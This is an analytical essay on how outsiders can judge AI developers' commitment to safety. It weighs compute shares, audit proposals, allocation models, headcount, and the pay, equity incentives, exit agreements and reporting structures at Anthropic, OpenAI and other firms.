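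Safety researchers often complain when commercially valuable work is excluded from safety spending, since some of the most useful safety techniques also have commercial value. People who worry about safety-washing, the relabelling of ordinary product work as safety, want the exclusion for the same reason. The first group is asking what the company's spending achieves and the second is asking what it reveals about motive, so neither is making a factual mistake. A method that achieves a lot for safety may reveal very little about motive if it would have paid for itself.

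Westover and Sheffield propose a definition for a third purpose, limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a rule that would substantially slow AI progress if a government or an agreement restricted the activities it covers. The rule should still work when companies redescribe their projects to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They note that treating everything an AI company does as capability work would meet these requirements. They reject that rule because companies need some unrestricted compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

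Their proposal therefore exempts some activities, including what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development. If these exemptions proved too hard to enforce, they would consider dropping one or both. They also treat any work that needs very little compute as negligible, whichever category it falls into. That is sensible for slowing AI down, because such work barely affects total compute use. It is a drawback for measuring safety effort, since a good deal of safety work needs little compute.

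A developer could use a strict definition when a regulator asks about capability compute and a generous one when a newspaper asks about safety. Publishing both figures and listing the disputed projects separately would remove most of the temptation to do this. In the example, the developer would report 6% for safety alone, 10% for work that serves both safety and capability, and 84% for the rest.

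### Can an auditor check the figures?

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing.) For research jobs, an entry would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data involved. It would also link to any other jobs or AI agents the job started, so an auditor could trace the chain of work. For customers' use, an entry would record which model answered, how much text it processed and whether the company later used the exchange for training.

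The company would then convert different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware was idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks.

An example of the output shows an invented company that is not slowing down. It spends 64% of its compute on capability R&D, 19% on serving customers, 4% on safeguard classifiers and 4% on other R&D. Another 7% is idle, and 2% serves customers in exchanges that feed back into training. In a second example, during a slowdown, capability R&D uses 20% and serving customers uses 51%.

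A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. The company would also publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capability work, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to appear. This would let outsiders judge the labels without seeing the whole database. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, requires of frontier developers, and later move it to a channel with heavier penalties, such as financial reports.

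Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company might use chips that its log does not cover, or describe capability research as something else, and employees under pressure to meet a target could do either without anyone planning a fraud. They argue that with additional measures, an auditor could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

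An error of that size would be acceptable for their purpose, since six percentage points hardly matter if capability R&D is supposed to fall from about two-thirds of compute to a fifth. But in the example, all R&D outside capability work comes to only 4% of compute, so the error would be larger than the quantity being measured. Such an audit could show that a developer had moved a large part of its compute away from capability research, but it might not distinguish a developer that devotes 2% of its compute to safety research from one that devotes 6%.

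Another obstacle is that "non-capabilities R&D" can include product development as well as safety research, so readers could not treat the 4% as safety's share. The same logs would be enough to calculate that share if the company added a label for safety and the auditor sampled those projects too. This would be a modest addition if the logging and auditing system already existed.

### What would more safety compute displace?

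Several proposals would set a minimum share of resources for safety. Gan cites Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes minimum compute shares for both transparent safety research and customers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has also discussed reserving resources for safety work.

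Whether a developer could afford such a minimum depends on where the chips would come from. Gan's model, in which a regulator divides a developer's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, can put rough numbers on the choice. It starts from shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. At those shares the developer takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. Capability advances at the pace

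φ(F) · (x·K)^½

where F is the level of capability so far, φ(F) is how productive an AI of that level is as a researcher, x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, and K is total compute. The exponent of ½ means that research has diminishing returns. Halving its share cuts the pace to 71% of what it was, not to 50%.

Suppose the developer doubles the safety share from 5% to 10% and takes the extra compute from capability research, whose share falls from 50% to 45%. The pace drops to the square root of 0.9, or about 95%. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so research capacity, which grows with its square root, doubles every twelve. The new finishing date T, in months, then solves

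0.95 · (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

The left side is proportional to the research done by month T at the slower pace, and the right side to the research needed to finish. Solving for T gives about 18.6 months, so doubling the safety share delays the end of the process by less than three weeks. If the extra safety compute comes from customers' share instead, there is no delay, but customers lose a ninth of their compute for the whole 18 months.

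Whether taking compute for safety from customers or from capability research does less harm depends mainly on what happens to the research chips when the research ends. If the developer can immediately use them to serve customers, each month of delay postpones a large improvement in service, so it is better to take the compute from customers. If the chips are not suited to serving customers, delay does little harm, and capability research should give up some compute as well. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers does less harm when their share of compute after the research ends would exceed 63.5%.

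The result also depends on how much a developer already spends on research. Gan finds that when research takes more than about 64% of compute spending, capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute for safety research, even if customers could use every chip taken from it. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If most of that was capability research, the company could not plausibly argue that more safety research has to take compute from customers.

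Executives may disagree, because the model has only one developer and represents competition only as a 12-month limit on any delay. In a close race, three weeks might decide who releases the better AI model first. That concern is understandable, but an executive who cites it as the reason for refusing chips to safety is saying fairly directly that releasing first takes priority over that safety work.

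In its securities filing, as quoted by Gan, Anthropic says it treats its chips as "a single, fungible pool" and moves them between research, model building, customers and its own internal needs. It also says that demand has usually exceeded supply. If so, the 6% was a choice, since Anthropic could have given the same chips to others who wanted them. The company warns, though, that it might one day hold infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs, so the pool may become less flexible.

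In Gan's model, safety compute also does more good early on, because safety knowledge reduces all later danger. Gan therefore finds that a developer should give safety more compute relative to customers at the start than at the end. In a scenario where going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance to 51%. Where the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures follow from assumed risks, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. Even so, the advantage of early safety compute counts against the loosest reading of OpenAI's pledge, under which most of the compute would have come in the last year.

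Gan also tests the case where a regulator must fix a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases he tries, committing early makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety work also advances capability, in which case the regulator cannot tell in advance which allocations are acceptable. The disputed boundary between safety and capability work is therefore a problem for setting minimum shares as well as for measurement.

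### Counting people and papers

Outsiders often rely on headcount because compute figures are so scarce. Former employees can usually estimate it, and staff lists on professional networks provide a rough check. But headcount can be a poor guide to a company's priorities. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it, according to Kahn. The team was respected, but by most accounts it could not get the chips for its most ambitious work. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its safety hiring in late 2023 would have viewed the company too favourably.

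Counting staff by job title can also understate safety work. An engineer who builds monitoring tools may sit in an infrastructure group, and a researcher on a model-training team may spend half the week making the model more honest. Neither would appear in a count of the safety department. A company that spreads a safety team's members across its other research groups, as OpenAI said it was doing in 2024, will seem to have cut its safety staff whether or not they continue the same work.

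AI agents are making headcount a less useful measure of safety effort. Anthropic estimates, according to IT之家, that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it. When agents do that much, ten researchers with a large compute budget may run more experiments than fifty without one. A developer could also greatly expand its capability research without hiring anyone, leaving its ratio of safety staff to other staff unchanged.

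Published papers are easier to count than chips or people. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A count like this is a reasonable guide to which safety topics the companies work on in public, but a poor measure of how much they spend, because one paper may take two people a month and another a large team a year.

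The share of a company's papers that are about safety is a weak measure of its safety effort. Developers have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret, and they gain goodwill by publishing safety research. A company could raise its safety share to 100% by publishing nothing else, without doing any more safety work. Some safety results also stay private because the details could be dangerous, as with tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A company that specialises in those tests will look less active on safety than it is.

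Both proxies are more useful for following one company over time than for comparing companies. If a developer nearly stops publishing safety research while its publication policy stays the same, or if its safety team shrinks by half with no sign that the members have moved elsewhere in the company, its safety effort has probably fallen.

### How far can cheap safety work explain a small share?

Safety research may need fewer chips than training does. A biologist who spends two weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model uses very little compute, and so does a researcher who writes the rules for when a launch must stop. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips for months. Even a company that valued the two kinds of work equally would use far more compute for training.

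A formula for research output helps to show how far apart. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats progress in AI software as proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

where labour can come from people or from AI. He takes the equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and uses it to argue that growth in compute explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, and compute is no use without ideas to test. With this equation, doubling the compute raises output by 37%, and a team that wants the most progress for its money should spend 45% of its budget on compute.

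Nobody has measured the exponents for safety research. Suppose compute matters much less there than in capability research, with exponents of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour. A safety team that spends its money well would then put 20% of its budget into compute. If a company gave safety and capability research $10 million each, the safety team would buy $2 million of compute and the capability team $4.5 million, so safety would get 31% of the compute despite having half the money.

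The same assumptions can be used to estimate safety's share of the whole R&D budget from Anthropic's figure. If safety gets 6% of R&D compute, and each side divides its budget optimally between compute and other inputs, that share is about 13%. Safety research's lower need for chips could therefore explain a good part of the gap between 6% and the one-third that Bengio and colleagues want, but on these numbers most of the gap remains. Counting some of the work that serves both safety and capabilities would narrow it further. On the strict definition, safety's share would reach a third only if compute were almost irrelevant to safety research, with an exponent of about 0.06.

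That seems too low for the field as a whole, because some safety research needs a lot of compute. Testing whether an alignment method works on a frontier model means training or running a frontier model many times. The Superalignment team's requests for more chips are evidence that its members did not consider compute a minor input. A small share is therefore easier to excuse at a company that usually grants safety researchers' requests for chips the first time than at one with many unmet requests.

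## How are executives and safety staff paid?

Outsiders know more about executives' pay than about chips, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to disclose what it pays its top officers. Anthropic did so in October 2026, when it filed to list its shares. According to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17,958,298 for 2025. That included a salary of $654,167 and $4,010,641 in "other compensation", most of which was the $2.7 million the company spent on his personal security.

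That leaves about $13.3 million. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, values Amodei's stock and options for the year at about $13 million, so the total can't include a large cash bonus. If Amodei has a financial reason to launch early, it comes from his shares.

KSL's *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* reports that his sister Daniela, the company's president, received $16.4 million. Their salaries were the same, and most of the difference between their totals is the cost of security. In July 2026 both salaries rose to $1.4 million. During the year Anthropic also gave each of them about 1.4 million stock options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. The units pay out quarterly over several years, if the company has listed its shares and the Amodeis still work there.

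Neither of those conditions concerns safety. News reports can omit details of an award, so the plan documents may still contain a safety condition, and the board could consider safety when it decides how much to grant each year. Unlike a banker's bonus that the bank can cancel when loans go bad, the Amodeis' units, as reported, lose value only if the share price falls.

### Seven nearly equal stakes

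According to the filing, "Each co-founder is paid equal compensation." Anthropic has seven co-founders by its own definition, and Lichtenberg (2026) lists their holdings in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Chris Olah, who leads research on how models work internally, has 242.9 million shares, compared with 244.2 million for Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, and 240.6 million for Dario Amodei. These three stakes were each worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 23 November, a few days after the listing.

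A founder who does safety research therefore owns slightly more of the company than its chief executive does. The recent awards are better evidence of what the company values now than the equal stakes, which could be left over from a bargain among friends in 2021. The filing gives pay details only for the Amodeis, but all seven founders hold identical numbers of options and stock units that vest by late November, and Gerut infers that the other five got the same grants. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told her that founders' pay usually becomes unequal as companies link it to people's positions. That had not happened at Anthropic after more than five years.

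This equality may not extend beyond the founders. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, earned $720,250 in 2025, more than the chief executive's salary, and his option grant had separate terms. We also cannot tell from Olah's stake what Anthropic pays a safety researcher who joined last year.

The founders' equity stakes also make their salaries almost irrelevant as an incentive. A one-cent change in the share price changes the value of Dario Amodei's holding by $2.4 million, more than his annual salary.

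### The promise to give away 80%

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, exact amounts or recipients.

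If Dario Amodei keeps his promise, he will have about 48 million shares left, worth $4.2 billion at the same closing price. He will personally gain much less from a rising share price, though a three-cent change would still alter the value of his shares by as much as his salary. But the charities' money also depends on the share price, so a founder who cares about them has an unselfish reason to want it high, and might feel more comfortable acting on that reason than on a wish to be richer.

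The pledge is some evidence that the founders do not mainly want to keep the money. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a dangerous model, since a person can be generous with a fortune and still take risks to make it. Transferring the shares irrevocably would be stronger evidence of generosity, but not of how they would treat such a model.

### What other companies reward

xAI belongs to SpaceX, which merged with it in February 2026. SpaceX has granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, two very large share awards. The larger consists of one billion shares in 15 equal parts, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). To receive all of them, Musk has to bring SpaceX to a market value of $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*,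 quotes the rule that each part requires both its market-value target and the colony. The two criteria therefore have no separate weights, and Musk gets nothing for meeting only one of them.

The smaller award, which replaced one that Musk had at xAI, rewards growth in SpaceX's value and computing power. The Edge Singapore reports that it covers 302.1 million shares in 12 equal parts, with market-value targets from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. None of it vests until SpaceX has data centres outside Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year.

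The Mars colony goal gives nobody at xAI a reason to test a model for longer. A defender could still call it a safety goal, because SpaceX presents settling other planets as protection against the loss of human civilisation on Earth.

These awards probably have little effect on Musk's everyday decisions. *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX calls the Mars and data-centre milestones "improbable". The awards have no deadline, and Musk can vote the shares even if he never meets the targets. The shares he already owns are a more immediate incentive.

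Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported pay of $10.9 million for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in 2025, including $8.8 million for his security. KSL notes that the figure was $213.9 million on another official measure, which includes changes in the value of shares he has not yet received. About 60% of the target value of his December 2022 award depended on Alphabet's return to shareholders compared with other companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms. The other 40% required only that he stay. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has for years taken a salary of $1 and no bonus, so his financial incentive is the stake he already holds. Both men run much more than an AI laboratory, so their pay is weak evidence of how either company rewards the people who run its AI research.

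OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential registration statement and that a listing "may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Outsiders can't get pay figures from a confidential filing. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. Leike complained a year later that products had pushed safety aside. If Altman's financial position had not changed by then, the dispute is a reason not to explain everything by share ownership, because an executive can want to beat competitors without being paid for it.

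### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft offers a precedent for tying executives' pay to a protective goal. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into senior American officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems, and a government review board later blamed a string of avoidable errors by the company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's annual bonus would depend on cybersecurity.

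For example, Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, had a target bonus of $2,483,334 for the 2025 financial year, half of which depended on revenue and operating income, according to Fintool's *Judson Althoff*. If the other half was for individual performance, cybersecurity would account for a third of that half, which is about $414,000 or 17% of the bonus. His total pay was $28.2 million, including $23.7 million in stock, so the cybersecurity portion would be roughly 1.5% of the total.

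Althoff would gain far more from a modest rise in Microsoft's share price than from a perfect security score. A board that wants to know how much a safety criterion matters should therefore compare the money that depends on it with total pay, including shares, because an announcement that safety decides "a third" of something can mean very little money. A small sum can still get an executive's attention, especially if missing it is embarrassing in front of colleagues.

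| Who | Reported conditions | Part that depends on safety or security |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and Daniela Amodei, 2026 stock units | Anthropic lists its shares, and they stay | None reported |
| Musk, larger award | Market value up to $7.5 trillion and a Mars colony, both required | None reported |
| Musk, former xAI award | Market value up to $6.565 trillion and data centres in space, both required | None reported |
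| Pichai, 2022 award | 60% relative shareholder return, 40% staying | None |
| Microsoft's senior leaders, annual bonus | Half financial results, with cybersecurity a third of the individual part | About 17% of the bonus |

An AI developer could copy Microsoft's bonus, but its board would have no agreed measure of AI safety work. Security is easier to assess because failures often leave evidence, such as stolen data or an unpatched server. The board could instead reward narrower things, such as finishing the planned tests before launch or fixing known weaknesses on time. Executives would then have a reason to plan fewer tests, so someone whose bonus doesn't depend on completing them should write the plan.

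### What job advertisements leave out

For employees below the top officers, the main public evidence of pay is the salary ranges in job advertisements. In August 2026 Anthropic offered base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on catastrophic risks from its models.

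OpenAI's figure is 37% above the top of Anthropic's range, but the jobs are at different companies and very different levels, and OpenAI was filling a single post that Altman described as stressful. The gap therefore does not show that safety work pays better. A useful comparison would use advertisements from the same month for a safety researcher and a capability researcher of the same grade at the same developer.

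Even that comparison would cover only part of their pay. California requires most employers to publish a salary range, but the range does not have to include bonuses or shares. Suppose a developer advertises a safety research job and a capability research job, both at $350,000 to $450,000. It pays both hires a salary of $400,000, but the safety researcher also gets shares worth $300,000 a year and the capability researcher gets shares worth $1.5 million a year. The capability researcher earns 2.7 times as much in total, and the advertised ranges would not show the difference.

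Individual negotiation makes such gaps plausible. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta's technology chief disputed. A job advertisement wouldn't show even an offer a tenth of that size. The advertised ranges are also wide. An engineer at the top of Anthropic's range earns 27% more than one at the bottom, excluding shares.

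A board can avoid this guesswork by asking for total pay by role and grade, with shares valued at the date they were granted. It should also ask about the offers that candidates turned down, since payroll records won't show whether safety candidates keep refusing because a rival or the company's own product teams pay more.

### How a delay costs safety staff money

Shares are often the largest part of a researcher's pay, and they give safety staff a financial interest in launches. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17 and fell to $88.91 the next day, Canelakes reports. An employee with 20,000 shares would have lost about $165,000 on paper that day. If delaying a launch for safety reasons caused a similar fall, the evaluators who recommended the delay would lose money along with the sales team.

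For most employees this incentive is weak. One engineer's choice to spend an afternoon on a feature or on a safety check has almost no effect on the value of a company worth over a trillion dollars, so it barely changes her pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of the bonus for features therefore hardly arises. The incentive is much stronger for the few people who can stop a launch, because their decision may move the share price. At Anthropic, these people include Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

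Shareholders do have a reason to avoid disasters, because a catastrophe could make their shares worthless. But they can't lose more than the whole value of their shares, and much of the harm would fall on other people. Let c be the fraction of the company's value that a delay would cost, and let d be the amount by which it would reduce the probability of a disaster that wipes out the company. Someone who cares only about the share price favours the delay when

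d > c

If the disaster would also harm outsiders by h times the company's value, and everyone's losses count equally, the delay is worthwhile when

d > c / (1 + h)

Suppose a delay would cost 5% of the company's value, and a disaster would wipe out that value and do outsiders nine times as much damage. Shareholders would want the delay only if it cut the risk of disaster by more than five percentage points, but a cut of just over half a point would justify it once outsiders' losses are counted. If the delay would cut the risk by two points, an employee who thought only of her shares would vote to launch, even though the delay would prevent four times as much expected damage as it cost.

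Limits on when shareholders can sell make this worse. Most of Anthropic's shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders cannot sell for up to 365 days. An employee who plans to buy a house when the restriction ends next spring has a reason to fear bad news before then, even if she expects the share price to recover within a year.

Giving shares away doesn't fully remove an employee's interest in the share price. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, and the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge. Someone who pledges 10,000 shares on those terms sends 40,000 to charity, worth $3.5 million at the closing price on 23 November. A 10% fall would cost the charities $350,000. The employee no longer benefits personally from those shares, but if she chose the charities carefully, she may mind their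 loss more than losing the 10,000 shares herself.

Further contributions to Anthropic's charitable fund also depend on the company's growth. The company has put 5% of its shares into the fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. A safety hold that slowed growth could delay the next contribution.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including the effect on compensation. This would show which managers would lose a bonus and how much each person in the launch meeting could lose. The board could then protect the people who make the safety judgement, for example by paying them more in cash and less in shares. Anthropic already applies this idea to the trust that will generally elect most of its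 directors. The trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The same reasoning would apply to the staff who decide whether a model has passed its tests.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The people who told Kahn that the Superalignment team's requests for chips had been refused feared, with good reason, that they would lose their shares. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

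Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would never do so because someone refused to sign. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

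Altman's explanation could be true, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, and companies often ask for silence in return for severance pay. But severance is extra money, whereas this equity was pay for work already done. OpenAI's quick reversal is consistent with Kerr's description of managers who are surprised by what their own rules reward, but also with a company dropping the rule because the public had found out about it.

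Whatever their motive, the agreements made the silence of former safety staff unreliable as evidence that they had little to complain about, which is how an outsider might have read it before May 2024. Some had agreed to stay silent, and others were protecting their savings. Because speaking freely put money at risk, Kokotajlo's refusal is a costly signal of his sincerity. Somebody with only a mild grievance is unlikely to have given up so much to keep the right to air it.

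Withdrawing the terms removed the threat, but former employees who still hold shares in a developer have a financial reason to stay quiet. They lose money if their criticism scares off investors or customers.

### Money and mission at Anthropic

By 2026 Anthropic's leaders had a related worry, that employees might join for the money or change once they had it. The company has reportedly begun asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Fore, citing Axios, reports that Dario Amodei is concerned about whether the company can keep staff who are committed to its mission when the financial rewards are so large.

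Anthropic probably learns little about candidates from the question. Anyone can say "I would be fine with that", and some applicants pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had honestly answered no. If Anthropic rejects candidates who do that, it may end up selecting people who are better at pretending.

The question is more useful as evidence about the leaders. They apparently think that share wealth could weaken employees' support for a costly safety decision, and they are willing to raise the possibility of a complete loss with people they are trying to recruit. A sceptic would answer that the question is also good publicity. Changing how the company pays people would be more convincing because it would cost the company money. For example, the company could let safety evaluators take cash instead of shares, or promise to compensate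 staff if a safety hold lowered the share price.

### What equal pay would mean

If a board found that its safety and capability researchers earn the same at each grade, its executives would probably say that the company values both kinds of work equally. The equal awards to Anthropic's founders fit that explanation, since nothing forced the company to give the head of interpretability research as much as the chief compute officer.

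For ordinary staff, the labour market explains equal pay at least as well as the company's priorities do. Researchers like Leike could switch to capability work if it paid better, so even a company that valued safety research mainly as publicity would have to pay them the going rate. Equal pay is therefore weak evidence of priorities. Lower pay for safety staff with the same skills would be more informative, because the company would be relying on their conscience to keep them in the job.

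Paying both groups equally in shares can also give them the same stake in growth. A developer that really respects safety work may pay this way, but doing so gives the people who may need to stop a launch a financial reason to let it go ahead. A developer that paid its evaluators less in shares and more in cash might seem to value them less, even though it was protecting their judgement.

To judge whether a developer pays safety staff well because it values their work or because it has to compete for them, an auditor could look at specialists whom capability teams don't want. An expert in biological weapons who tests models for dangerous knowledge may have few other offers from AI companies, and her alternative might be a university salary. If a developer pays her as much as an engineer of the same grade, competition for staff is unlikely to be the reason.

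## Who is promoted, who leaves, and whom does safety report to?

Two researchers on the same pay can have different prospects if the senior jobs usually go to people who build products. No frontier developer publishes promotion rates by type of work, so outsiders cannot check whether capability researchers rise faster than safety researchers. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the careers of people in senior posts, the number of managers between the head of safety and the chief executive, and what happens to a safety team after its leader leaves.

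Most of the evidence here is about OpenAI, whose reorganisations reporters have followed closely. That makes its record easier to criticise, but a company with less coverage may have a worse record.

### The careers of safety leaders

People who do safety work at OpenAI can reach senior posts. Johannes Heidecke joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. When he left in July 2026, OpenAI put its head of alignment, Mia Glaese, in charge of all its safety teams, with the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems.

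The record is less encouraging for Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Its first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, capitalism and geopolitics. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare applications and described himself as an intern. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team. After about five months he moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

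Mądry's move is the most worrying of the three, because better reasoning makes models more capable. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". But OpenAI may have wanted a strong researcher on an important technical project, and Candela said that years of management had cut him off from hands-on work. One such move proves little, but if able people regularly left safety for capability work and few went the other way, it would suggest that capability work offered better careers, whatever each person's reasons.

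A promotion can also mislead. Glaese's new job covers both research and safety, so an organisation chart shows that a safety researcher was promoted. But if she now spends most of her time on training runs, the safety teams have lost a leader. The same doubt applies to Mark Chen, whom OpenAI promoted from senior vice president of research to chief research officer in March 2025. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*, his job was to push the frontier "in capability and safety". A board could look at how such people spend their time and which projects get their new hires.

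### How far is safety from the chief executive?

OpenAI's head of safety is further from Altman in the reporting line than at the start of 2026. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Altman told staff on 24 March he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. Safety moved under Chen and security under Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a secondhand account. The July reorganisation added another level of management. WIRED reported that Jain would report to Glaese, and the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* notes that Glaese reports to Chen. If Chen reports to Altman, two managers, Glaese and Chen, now separate the head of safety from the chief executive.

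Each manager between the safety team and the chief executive may soften bad news or hold it back. If every manager passed on 80% of unwelcome warnings, 80% would reach the chief executive through one manager and 64% through two.

OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy (2026), in *OpenAI*, and companies usually add managers as they grow. In his memo about the July change, Chen also gave a reason to expect better safety work, writing that integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Problems found during training are often easier to fix than problems found a week before release. But Chen also wrote that release cycles "have come down greatly", so OpenAI may have cared more about safety work keeping up with a faster schedule than about safety staff influencing that schedule.

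Critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. Chen is responsible for research progress and also supervises the people whose findings might slow it. The board could check whether this matters by reading the warnings safety staff wrote in the past year and seeing which ones reached Altman or the directors. It could also let the head of safety contact the directors without going through Chen. In the drug industry, fraud settlements go further and restrict whom a compliance officer may report to.

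### Empty posts

OpenAI seems to have had no head of Preparedness for about ten months, from Candela's move in spring 2025 until Scandinaro arrived in February 2026. It was advertising the job in December 2025. A company that leaves a senior job empty for that long probably doesn't think the work is urgent.

OpenAI would dispute that the post was empty. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over governing it. By this account, OpenAI abolished the job and later decided to bring it back. Specialists who can lead such work are also scarce, and a careful search takes time.

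In July 2026 OpenAI again divided safety work among several leaders, having gone from shared responsibility to a single head and back in about 16 months. This looks more like uncertainty about how to organise the work than a settled plan to downgrade it. Even so, every change takes up staff time and makes it harder to know who is responsible for a missed warning.

OpenAI filled the post of head of safety systems much faster. Jain took over on an interim basis when Heidecke's departure became public, and by 18 August a spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety". The spokesperson did not make clear whether her appointment had become permanent.

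### Who can stop a release?

A head of safety who works closely with the chief executive but can only advise may have less influence than a junior manager who must approve launches. Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders decide. In April 2025 the group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. OpenAI did not name the other members in the document that introduced the group.

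The chair serves for one year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". But a chair who blocks a popular launch may soon depend on the people she frustrated for her next job. A longer term, or a guaranteed post afterwards, would give her more freedom to block launches.

The board's Safety and Security Committee was at first meant to make recommendations, Fortune reported, and Altman was a member. He had left by September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*), and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. This was an improvement on paper, because the committee gained power and no longer included the executive whose plans it was supposed to check.

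The directors still depend on employees to tell them what the tests found, and those employees change often. The committee originally included five senior employees. Obsolete found that only two of them were still in the same or similar jobs by April 2025.

At Anthropic, a safety leader such as Evan Hubinger can object to a launch, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer as well, so one person was responsible for both research progress and the limits on it. Any objection to Chen's double role at OpenAI applies to this one too. As a co-founder, Kaplan also has a very large financial interest in the share price.

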